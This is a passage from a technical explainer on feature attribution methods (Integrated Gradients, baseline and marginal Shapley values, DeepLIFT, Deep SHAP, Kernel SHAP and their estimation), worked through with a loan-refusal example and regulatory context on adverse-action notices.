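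The comment was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026, although the agency had recently amended Regulation B, which the comment is part of. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The changes listed on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page concern unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose lending programmes. None concerns how lenders choose reasons for a refusal. However, the page only summarises the changes, and the CFPB said there that an updated text of the regulation would follow. A separate rule, issued on 1 May, removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, but that duty is different from notifying applicants.

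The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes two circulars on refusal notices, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. One dealt specifically with credit decisions based on complex algorithms.

### Probabilities and log-odds

An explanation also depends on the scale of the model's output, which may be log-odds instead of probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. The loan model's four predictions become −2.197, −1.386, −0.847 and +1.386. Their weighted average is

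0.4 × (−2.197) + 0.1 × (−1.386) + 0.1 × (−0.847) + 0.4 × 1.386 = −0.548.

This base value converts to a probability of 36.6%, but the average predicted risk is 41%. The conversion is not linear, so converting the average log-odds does not give the average probability. A user who takes the converted base value for the average risk will underestimate it by more than four percentage points.

With marginal values and all applicants as the reference group, the applicant's income gets +0.832 and the missed payment gets +1.102. They add up to 1.934, the distance from the base value of −0.548 to the applicant's output of 1.386. But neither number is a fixed change in probability. Adding income's 0.832 to the base value raises the probability from 36.6% to 57.1%, or by 20.4 points. Adding it after the missed payment raises the probability from 63.5% to 80%, or by 16.5 points. Converting each attribution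 separately from the base value gives 20.4 points for income and 26.9 for the missed payment. These add up to 47.3 points, but the probability rises by only 43.4 points in total. To get attributions in probabilities, we have to recompute them from the model's probabilities, which gives 17 points for income and 22 for the missed payment, from a base of 41%.

Each attribution in log-odds converts into a factor that multiplies the odds. The base value corresponds to odds of 0.58 to 1. Income multiplies the odds by e^0.832 = 2.30 and the missed payment by e^1.102 = 3.01, which brings the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

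Log-odds are the more natural scale for a logistic regression because the model is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. However, an applicant will probably find percentage points easier to understand.

The bank could also explain the decision itself, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. At a limit of 0.30, it refuses only applicants with both problems, who make up 40% of the total. The base value is then 0.40. Income and the missed payment get 0.30 each because a refusal requires both problems, even though the missed payment raises the risk more.

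### Starting points for text and images

A loan applicant can be compared with other applicants, but an image or a sentence has no obvious starting point for comparison. Averaging many photographs produces a blur, and averaging several sentences doesn't produce a sentence. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey list substitutes that researchers use, including an input of all zeros, a blurred version of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. For a classifier with several classes, they use the score before it is converted to a probability as the output, so the warning about scales also applies here.

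The choice of substitute changes what the attributions measure. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, even if the model recognised the object by its black outline. A blurred image keeps the broad shapes and colours, so the attributions mainly measure the effect of the fine detail. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the attributions measure the effect of the wording.

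For text, another approach is to replace the unknown words with other words, either drawn at random or chosen to fit the known ones. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. In Lu's reference ranking, "plot" contributes more to the negative classification than any word except "confusing". But the model gave one of the replacement sentences, "practice is fun but brief", a 51% probability of being negative, and changing "practice" to "plot" lowered that to 3%. In that comparison, "plot" seems to make the review much less negative because "practice" happened to push the model further towards negative.

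Lu's remedy is to use replacements that carry no information about the class, so that learning the replacement word would not change the probability of a negative review. The method approximates this by reweighting replacements according to the model's uncertainty. The reference ranking came from testing several rankings that language researchers had proposed, so the evidence for this example depends on that test.

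A neutral replacement doesn't always exist. In the loan model, the average predicted risk is 0.14 for applicants with a stable income and 0.68 for those with an unstable one, compared with 0.41 overall. Both values are informative, so this feature can't meet Lu's condition. A language has thousands of words, so a nearly neutral one is easier to find, but a word that is neutral on its own can still change the meaning of the words around it.

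## Path methods: Integrated Gradients and its relation to the Shapley value

So far, comparing the refused applicant with a single baseline person has meant switching whole features, so her income was always either the baseline's or her own. Path methods instead change the features gradually, along a continuous path from the baseline x′ to the input x, and credit each feature with the part of the change in the prediction that comes from its own movement. The best-known path method is Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced for neural networks.

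### Adding up gradients along a path

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. In a linear model these are the weights, and a feature's contribution is exactly its weight times its difference from the baseline.

For other models, the same calculation can fail. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The outputs at x = 2 and at the baseline x = 0 differ by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the feature would get no credit.

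Path methods avoid this by collecting the gradient along the whole way. Let γ(t) be the position at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The attribution of feature i is

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(t)) × γ_i′(t) dt,

the slope in the direction of feature i times the speed at which that feature moves, added up over time. By the chain rule, the sum of these products over all features is the rate at which the prediction changes along the path. Therefore

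Σ A_i = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) f(γ(t)) dt = f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = f(x) − f(x′).

This is the continuous version of the sum in which all the intermediate values cancel. It holds for every path on which the gradient exists at almost every point.

Integrated Gradients uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each feature then moves at the constant speed x_i − x′_i, so

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

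In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The distance is 2, so the feature gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

To apply the method to the loan model, we need predictions for values between 0 and 1. We can get them from the formula f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.4ab if we read a and b as scores for how unstable the income is and how serious the missed payment was. The line from the baseline (0, 0), where the risk is 0.10, to the applicant at (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). Along this line, the slope in a is 0.1 + 0.4t, which averages 0.30, so income gets 0.30. The slope in b is 0.2 + 0.4t, which averages 0.40, so the missed payment gets 0.40. The two attributions add up to the whole gap of 0.70.

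Other paths divide the same total differently. If the features change one at a time, income gets 0.10 and the missed payment 0.60 in one order, and 0.50 and 0.20 in the other. Averaging the two orders again gives 0.30 and 0.40, the applicant's Shapley values against this baseline. Baseline Shapley averages over n! paths, each changing one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows a single path on which all features move together.

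Software replaces the integral with an average of the gradients at evenly spaced points. With 20 points, at t = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, the loan formula gives 0.31 and 0.41, which overshoots the gap by 0.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the total roughly matches f(x) − f(x′) and using more points if it doesn't. This check can't detect errors that cancel between features.

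They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a disease target. Several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The network couldn't distinguish these atoms because it did not fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms. Researchers have since applied path attributions inside networks too, attributing an activation in one layer to the activations in an earlier one, as the forum post *Interpretability* describes.

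### Learning about the applicant and changing her inputs

A path from the baseline to the applicant resembles the observer's route from 0.41 to 0.80, but its steps change the input rather than what the observer knows. When the observer learns that the applicant's income is unstable, the expected prediction rises to 0.68 only because the observer stops considering applicants with a stable income. In Integrated Gradients, the model receives a series of complete inputs, from the baseline person to the applicant, and computes an ordinary prediction for each.

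Once someone has chosen the baseline, the population therefore doesn't affect the attributions. If missed payments became more common among people with unstable incomes, the 0.68 would rise, but income's 0.30 from Integrated Gradients would stay the same. A feature also can't get credit for its statistical association with other features, because the partial derivative holds them fixed. A feature that the model ignores gets zero because its slope is zero everywhere.

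Relying on gradients also limits which models Integrated Gradients can explain. A decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the integral misses the jumps. Sundararajan and Najmi note that Integrated Gradients doesn't apply to tree ensembles for this reason. Shapley-style attribution can instead use the model's expected output, which is defined for any model, including a tree.

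### The Shapley value as an integral

Every Shapley value is nevertheless an integrated gradient of some function. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen (not the Art Owen who divided variance among features) found a way to extend a value function v from sets of features to probabilities. Suppose the observer learns each feature i independently with probability t_i. The expected value of v is then

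M(t₁, …, t_n) = Σ_S v(S) × Π_{i in S} t_i × Π_{i not in S} (1 − t_i).

This is the multilinear extension of v. If every probability is 0 or 1, M equals v for the corresponding set.

For the refused applicant, let p be the probability that the observer learns about her income and q the probability for the missed payment. With conditional expectations,

M(p, q) = 0.41 + 0.27p + 0.29q − 0.17pq.

The slope in p is 0.27 − 0.17q, which equals 0.27(1 − q) + 0.10q. This is the average step for income: 0.27 if the observer doesn't know about the missed payment, and 0.10 if the observer does. Now let both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. Income's average slope along this diagonal is

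∫₀¹ [0.27(1 − t) + 0.10t] dt = 0.135 + 0.05 = 0.185,

its Shapley value. For the missed payment, the integral of 0.29(1 − t) + 0.12t is 0.205.

The result holds for any number of features because random arrival times can generate a random order. If each feature has an independent, uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1, and we reveal the features in order of arrival, all orders are equally likely. When feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, independently of the others. The average step for feature i is then the partial derivative of M with respect to feature i at (t, …, t), and averaging over all arrival times gives the integral.

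The Shapley value is therefore Integrated Gradients applied to M along the diagonal from nothing known to everything known. Halfway along this diagonal, the observer knows each fact with probability one half, but the applicant's actual number of missed payments is unchanged.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same numbers for some models. In the loan example, switching features from the baseline (0, 0) to the applicant's values gives v = 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80 for the four sets, so the multilinear extension is 0.1 + 0.1p + 0.2q + 0.4pq. This is the loan formula itself, which is why both methods gave 0.30 and 0.40. The methods agree for every model whose formula is linear in each feature separately, however many features it multiplies together, and for every additive model, even if the curves for individual features are not straight.

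### Cutting each feature into small steps

The second link works for smooth models in general. Sundararajan and Najmi divide the change in each feature into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. A model with two features has 2m players, and the Shapley value averages over all orders of their steps. A feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its m steps. With m = 1, this is baseline Shapley. As m grows, most random orders mix the two features' steps fairly evenly, so the route stays close to the straight line and the attributions converge to those of Integrated Gradients.

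For the loan formula, the number of steps makes no difference. To see the change, take two other functions, the cube of a sum, (x₁ + x₂)³, and the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). In both cases the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (5, 1):

| Steps per feature | (x₁ + x₂)³: x₁, x₂ | min(x₁, x₂): x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley) | 170, 46 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 175, 41 | 0.333, 0.667 |
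| 5 | 178, 38 | 0.167, 0.833 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 180, 36 | 0, 1 |

The first row for the cube averages over the two orders. Changing x₁ raises the output by 125 if it changes first (from 0 to 125) and by 215 if it changes second (from 1 to 216), for an average of 170. Along the straight line, the output's slope is the same for both features at every point and averages 36. The first feature moves five units and the second moves one, so their attributions are 180 and 36. With m steps, the values are exactly 180 − 10/m and 36 + 10/m.

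In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one has any effect. Economists use this Aumann-Shapley value to divide shared costs. For each unit she demands, a participant pays the average marginal cost as everyone's demand grows proportionally from zero to its actual level. Integrated Gradients applies the same rule to features instead of participants. Baseline Shapley corresponds to another cost-sharing rule, named after Shapley and Martin Shubik, in which participants arrive one at a time with their full demands.

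### Where the two methods part

Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral, and an applicant's limits are $500,000 and $100,000. With a baseline of zero for both limits, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole $100,000 loan to collateral, because at every point on the line from the baseline to the applicant's limits, a little more collateral would increase the loan and a little more income would not. Baseline Shapley attributes $50,000 to each, because the loan would be zero if either limit were zero.

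The arXiv text of Sundararajan and Najmi prints different baseline Shapley values for this function, 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. They don't follow from the definition, which sets unknown features to their baseline value of 0:

- v(∅) = min(0, 0) = 0
- v({x₁}) = min(5, 0) = 0
- v({x₂}) = min(0, 1) = 0
- v({x₁, x₂}) = min(5, 1) = 1

Whichever feature changes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Leaving an unknown feature out of the minimum would produce the printed figures, because x₁ alone would then give 5 and x₂ alone would give 1. Raising either feature cannot lower the minimum, so no step can be negative, although Sundararajan and Najmi explain the negative figure by saying that x₂ pulls the minimum down. Three years earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues gave the correct split for the same function at (1, 3), and said that preferring one method's answer over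 the other's was somewhat subjective.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prefer Integrated Gradients to baseline Shapley. Their example is the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features moving from 0 to 2. The output is then 2¹⁰¹, and baseline Shapley gives half of it to each feature because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and the Integrated Gradients split equitable.

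Their preference makes sense if the values between 0 and 2 mean something. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, then x₁¹⁰⁰ and x₁ are the same, and the exponent reflects only how someone wrote the formula, but Integrated Gradients would still give x₁ almost all the credit.

Even with continuous features, the Integrated Gradients result depends on the scale used to record each feature. Suppose the bank replaces its instability score a with the square root of a, and adjusts the model so that every applicant's prediction stays the same. The ends of the scale are still 0 and 1, so the baseline Shapley values remain 0.30 and 0.40. But a straight line on the new scale is a curve on the old one, so Integrated Gradients now gives income 0.367 and the missed payment 0.333. The change of scale has changed the main reason for the refusal. A bank could face the same choice with income, which analysts sometimes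 enter in dollars and sometimes as a logarithm.

Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley also test the model on different inputs. With a black image as the baseline, the straight line used by Integrated Gradients consists of darker versions of the photograph, while baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these mixtures distort the attributions because they can be very different from anything in the training data. Avoiding them is an advantage of Integrated Gradients for images. The advantage is less clear for the loan model, where switching features produces applicants who could exist, while the straight line includes an impossible applicant with half a missed payment.

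### Which axioms single out each method

With features that are either present or absent, efficiency, symmetry, the dummy property and additivity leave only the Shapley value. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the corresponding conditions, including Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley. Both also satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that shifting or stretching a feature's scale, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions. (Taking a square root is not such a conversion.)

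Sundararajan and Najmi separate the two methods with one more axiom each. The axiom for baseline Shapley is demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature can't reduce its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates this axiom. If the collateral limit is $300,000 and the income limit is $100,000, the loan is $100,000 and Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit. If the income limit rises to $500,000, the loan grows to $300,000, but income's attribution falls to zero. With baseline Shapley, income's attribution rises from $50,000 to $150,000.

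The extra axiom for Integrated Gradients is proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. For example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ is 216 at (5, 1), so the attributions must be 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a prediction model, whose features often have no common unit.

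*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) pointed out gaps in the first uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients. The 2017 argument has two stages. The first is the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions). The second is the claim that, among path methods, only Integrated Gradients treats symmetric features equally.

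The first stage fails because these conditions permit combinations that give some paths negative weight. For the loan formula, take twice the result of moving income first and subtract the result of moving the missed payment first. This gives income 2 × 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.30 and the missed payment 2 × 0.60 − 0.20 = 1.00. The total is correct and the rule is linear, but income gets a negative attribution although it raises the risk everywhere. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such rules with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input, no attribution may be negative. The remaining rules are all the weighted averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Asymmetric Shapley values needed the same fix, applied to orders instead of paths.

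In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found the flaw in the second stage. Symmetry restricts a path only when two features have the same starting value and the same final value. A method can use a straight path in those cases and a different path in all others, and still treat symmetric features equally.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2025, give four corrected characterisations. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies any one of these sets of conditions:

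- It averages over no more than one path, no feature turns back on that path, and the method satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.
- It satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality.
- It satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and symmetric monotonicity. For networks with kinks in their output, non-decreasing positivity joins the list.
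- It divides products of powers in proportion to their exponents, and its attributions for a smooth function are the limit of those for the function's polynomial approximations.

In the first set, scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Any pair of baseline and input can be stretched until the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones, so every path must be a stretched copy of the path between those two points. On that path, all features start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry forces it to be straight.

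Symmetric monotonicity, in the third set, requires that if one feature's slope is at least as large as another's at every point, its attribution per unit of change must be at least as large too. In the cube example, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the attributions per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients gives 36 per unit for both features, but baseline Shapley gives 34 and 46. The condition can also apply to features of two different models, much like the strong monotonicity Young used for the Shapley value.

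Each characterisation is only as persuasive as its most specific condition. The requirement of a single path rules out baseline Shapley, and the rule for exponents nearly builds in the answer. Symmetric monotonicity is the most convincing of the four, but it applies to slopes, and a user who sees "no missed payment" and "missed payment" as the only possibilities has no reason to care about the slope between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

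Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that axioms these methods share (completeness, linearity and the dummy property) force an attribution to equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. They conclude that these axioms are too restrictive, because the axioms push all methods towards the gradient and its known weaknesses.

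Their bound also requires that two models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same attributions, which Integrated Gradients doesn't guarantee. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000(a − b)) to the loan formula changes no prediction by more than 0.001. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where a equals b, it increases the slope in a by 1 and decreases the slope in b by 1. Income's attribution rises from 0.30 to 1.30, and the missed payment's falls from 0.40 to −0.60. The baseline Shapley values change by less than 0.001, since they depend only on outputs. The added term is artificial, but a user of Integrated Gradients relies on the model's slopes being as meaningful as its predictions.

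Integrated Gradients can be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes the whole straight path from the baseline to the input, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on that path. Baseline Shapley gives 0.5 to each feature. Integrated Gradients would give the same answer if the kink were rounded off slightly.

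### Expected gradients

Integrated Gradients explains the distance from one baseline, which leaves the gap from the average prediction unexplained. Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients in 2019 to remove the dependence on a single baseline. The method draws baselines from the data and averages:

EG_i = E[(x_i − X′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i(X′ + T(x − X′))],

where X′ is a random member of the reference population and T is a random number between 0 and 1. For each baseline, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so on average they add up to f(x) − E[f(X′)]. The explanation therefore starts from the base value. Drawing T at random as well means that each sample needs only one gradient.

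With all loan applicants as the reference population, the applicant's income gets 0.17 and the missed payment 0.22. These equal her marginal Shapley values because Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley agree on the loan formula for every baseline. For a model with squares or kinks, the attributions can differ from the marginal Shapley values, just as Integrated Gradients can differ from baseline Shapley.

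*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) compared an all-black baseline with a set of 1,000 random training images, using a network that classifies small photographs. In pictures of a black plane, horse and ostrich, the dark pixels got little of the credit with the black baseline and much more with the training images. The main test used Deep SHAP, a different attribution method, but the same bias against dark pixels appeared with Integrated Gradients. Chen and colleagues judged the training-image results more sensible by looking at the pictures, so the test is better evidence that the black baseline is biased than that the training-image baselines are accurate.

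### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

Some methods avoid both the integral and the many feature orders by working backwards through a neural network. DeepLIFT, developed by Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje, runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline and compares every unit's activation in the two runs. It then passes the difference in output back layer by layer to the features.

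Its basic rule, called Rescale, applies to a unit that sums its inputs and then applies a non-linear function. The rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in the sum, and multiplies each input's contribution to the change in the sum by this ratio. If the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, each contribution is halved. The attributions still add up to the total difference, and a flat region at the input does not by itself make them zero, because the ratio uses the whole change from the baseline.

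The drawback is that the result can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function. Both use the operation ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1. The ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is 1/2, so x₁ gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. In g, the 1 is subtracted inside the first inner ReLU, so the sum goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the gradient of the function they compute.

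Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for ratios of finite differences. The formula they print does hold, however, because the intermediate difference cancels. The problem arises when several inputs feed into one unit, because a single ratio is then used for all of them. It disappears if the differences are small enough. Sarpong and Commey list the result that the Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients for small changes in the input.

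A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit as two groups. Chen and colleagues show that it computes the two groups' Shapley values exactly, then divides each group's value among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Rescale does the same with all inputs in one group. In the example, each group contains only one feature, so RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. With more features per group, it again only approximates the features' Shapley values.

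Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in their 2017 paper, combines this backward pass with Shapley values for the network's separate components. Its weakness is that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that computes x₁x₂x₃ by first multiplying x₁ by x₂ and then multiplying the result by x₃, with all three features going from 0 to 1. The last multiplication gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/2 to x₁x₂, and the first multiplication splits the latter half equally between x₁ and x₂. The attributions to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

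Applied to the whole function, both baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give 1/3 to each feature. Baseline Shapley averages over six orders, and each feature comes last in two of them. Deep SHAP treats x₁x₂ as one player in the last multiplication, which in effect leaves out the two orders in which x₃ comes between x₁ and x₂. In the four remaining orders, x₃ comes last twice and the others once each. The combined attribution therefore violates symmetry, even though the division within each component satisfies the Shapley axioms.

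The original version also compared the input with a single baseline, the average input. For the loan formula, this would start the explanation at 0.35 instead of the base value of 0.41. Chen and colleagues average over many baselines instead, and they extend the backward pass to chains of different models. For example, a bank might buy a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies and use them in its own model. The bank can calculate how much each score contributed and send that number to the company that supplied the score, which divides it among its own features. The applicant gets an explanation in terms of the original facts, and no company has to reveal its model, but all three have to use the same baselines.

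To split a score's contribution among the score's inputs, the method divides it by the score's change from the baseline. If the score hasn't changed, that would mean dividing by zero, so Chen and colleagues set the result to zero. A late payment that lowers a credit score by 10 points and a long credit history that raises it by 10 would then both get zero, even if the bank's model just added the score to other terms. Their exact Shapley values would be equal and opposite.

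Chen and colleagues tested a simulated chain of this kind on data about home-equity loans. They removed the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured the change in the prediction. Deep SHAP did about as well as the best methods that treat the whole chain as a black box, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Deep SHAP does not guarantee implementation invariance, and they suggest using exact axiomatic methods or interpretable models instead for high-stakes decisions. A loan decision is high-stakes, but they argue that neither alternative is feasible while the companies keep their models secret.

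## Computing and estimating the attributions

Deep SHAP uses the layered structure of a neural network to compute attributions quickly, but the results are approximate. For a method that can only run the model and read its output, the amount of computation depends on the number of feature subsets and the work of estimating v(S) for each one. A model with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, which is four for the loan model and more than a million for a model with 20 features. Estimating v(S) for a single subset usually means averaging many predictions.

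In one simulation, Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions of a model with eight features. For each prediction, they estimated v for 254 subsets, leaving out the empty and full sets, and averaged 250 model outputs per estimate. That comes to 250 × 254 × 250 = 15,875,000 runs of the model. With 20 features, the same procedure would take more than 65 billion.

### Sampling random orders

We can avoid going through every subset by drawing feature orders at random. We record each feature's step in every sampled order, then average that feature's steps. The averages still add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

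Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method also avoids computing the full average inside v(S). To estimate income's attribution, each draw picks a random feature order and a random person from the data. Features before income in that order take the applicant's values, and features after it take the other person's. The model then runs twice, first with the other person's income and then with the applicant's, and the second output minus the first is one estimate of the attribution.

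For the refused applicant, half of all draws give 0, 20% give 0.10 and 30% give 0.50. The draws average 0.17, her marginal Shapley value, with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 1,000 draws the standard error is about 0.007, and halving it takes four times as many draws. As Lundberg and Lee point out, the method samples separately for each feature, so the estimates may not add up exactly to the gap.

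Pairing each order with its reverse reduces the error. When two features interact, the interaction term goes to whichever comes later, so averaging over an order and its reverse splits the term equally between them. One such pair therefore gives the exact attributions when the value function has no interactions among three or more features. The loan model has only two orders, so one pair includes both.

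### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the attributions together by regression. It looks for the additive explanation that comes closest to v over all subsets, by minimising

Σ_S π(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i in S} φ_i]²,

with the weights

π(S) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)).

Here M is the number of features, s is the number of features in S, and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With 11 features, a subset of one feature has a weight of 1/11, and a subset of five has a weight of 1/1,386. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full set, so Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite, which forces φ₀ to equal v(∅) and the attributions to sum to the whole gap. LIME fits the same kind of regression but uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, so the result is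 generally not the Shapley value.

To see why the regression works, suppose the bank's model also uses a third feature, C, which is 1 for a newly opened account. The applicant has one, and her predicted risk is now 0.86:

| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| A (unstable income) | 0.68 |
| B (missed payment) | 0.70 |
| C (new account) | 0.47 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.71 |
| B and C | 0.73 |
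| All three | 0.86 |

The weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a single feature and 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a pair, so all six subsets between the empty and the full set count equally. The subset {A} fits exactly if income gets 0.68 − 0.41 = 0.27, its step when it comes first. The subset {B, C} fits exactly if the missed payment and the new account together get 0.32. The three attributions have to sum to 0.45, so that would leave 0.13 for income, its step when it comes last.

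Each feature therefore has two targets, and the best compromise is their average: 0.20 for income, 0.22 for the missed payment (from 0.29 and 0.15) and 0.06 for the new account (from 0.06 and 0.06). These sum to 0.48, which is 0.03 too much. Least squares removes this excess by subtracting 0.01 from each, leaving 0.19, 0.21 and 0.05. Averaging over all six orders gives the same numbers.

With more features, we can sample subsets and fit the regression to those. Each value of v then helps to estimate every attribution. Lundberg and Lee tested this method, Kernel SHAP, on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times and plotted its spread for one feature per tree. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling to reach the same accuracy, particularly when the regression included a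 penalty that pushes small attributions to zero.

The comparison somewhat favours Kernel SHAP. Its penalty suits a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features. The rival method started again for every feature, and it would have made better use of its model runs by adding the features one by one in a full ordering and recording every step. The results are shown in a chart, with no error figures in the text, so a user can't work out from them how many subsets are enough.

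### Choosing the subsets

Later work has mostly tried to choose the sample better. Kernel SHAP can also sample in pairs, drawing each subset together with its complement. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares this with paired orders on an example with ten features. Per draw, the estimates from paired orders varied much less. But a pair of orders takes 20 evaluations of v and a pair of subsets only two, so Kernel SHAP is preferable when evaluating v takes up most of the computing time, as it usually does.

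Musco and Witter's *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) changes the sampling probabilities. If we draw subsets in proportion to the Kernel SHAP weights, 38% of the draws for a model with 11 features contain either one feature or ten. According to *RelShap* (2026), their method, Leverage SHAP, first picks a subset size, with roughly equal probability for each, and then picks a random subset of that size. Subsets of one or ten features then make up 20% of the draws. The regression corrects for the altered probabilities, so it still estimates the Shapley value, and the method has a mathematical guarantee of accuracy.

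*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) proposes a sampler that never draws the same subset twice. It performed about as well as the sampler in *shapr*, which allows repeats.

*shapr* can also decide for itself when to stop. It adds subsets in batches and estimates the sampling error by the bootstrap, which means repeating the calculation on random resamples of the subsets drawn so far. When the estimated error is small enough, it stops. A second paper, Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, measured how far the results were from those with all subsets:

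| Data | Features | Subsets used | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, income above $50,000 | 11 | All 2,048 | 0 |
| Life expectancy by country | 16 | 2,744 of 65,536 | 0.038 |
| Simulated | 21 | 200 of 2,097,152 | 0.00008 |

The life-expectancy model's output is in years, so the median error was about two weeks. But a median gives little information about the worst features. In the simulated data, one of the 21 features had visibly less accurate attributions than the rest.

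The number of features is evidently a poor predictor of how many subsets are needed. If v is additive, the regression can recover all 21 attributions from as few as 20 well-chosen subsets. The models in all three tests were linear, and the simulated features had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3, which probably kept v close to additive. On the census data, the run with the stopping rule took 17 minutes, almost as long as the 19 minutes for the ordinary calculation with all subsets.

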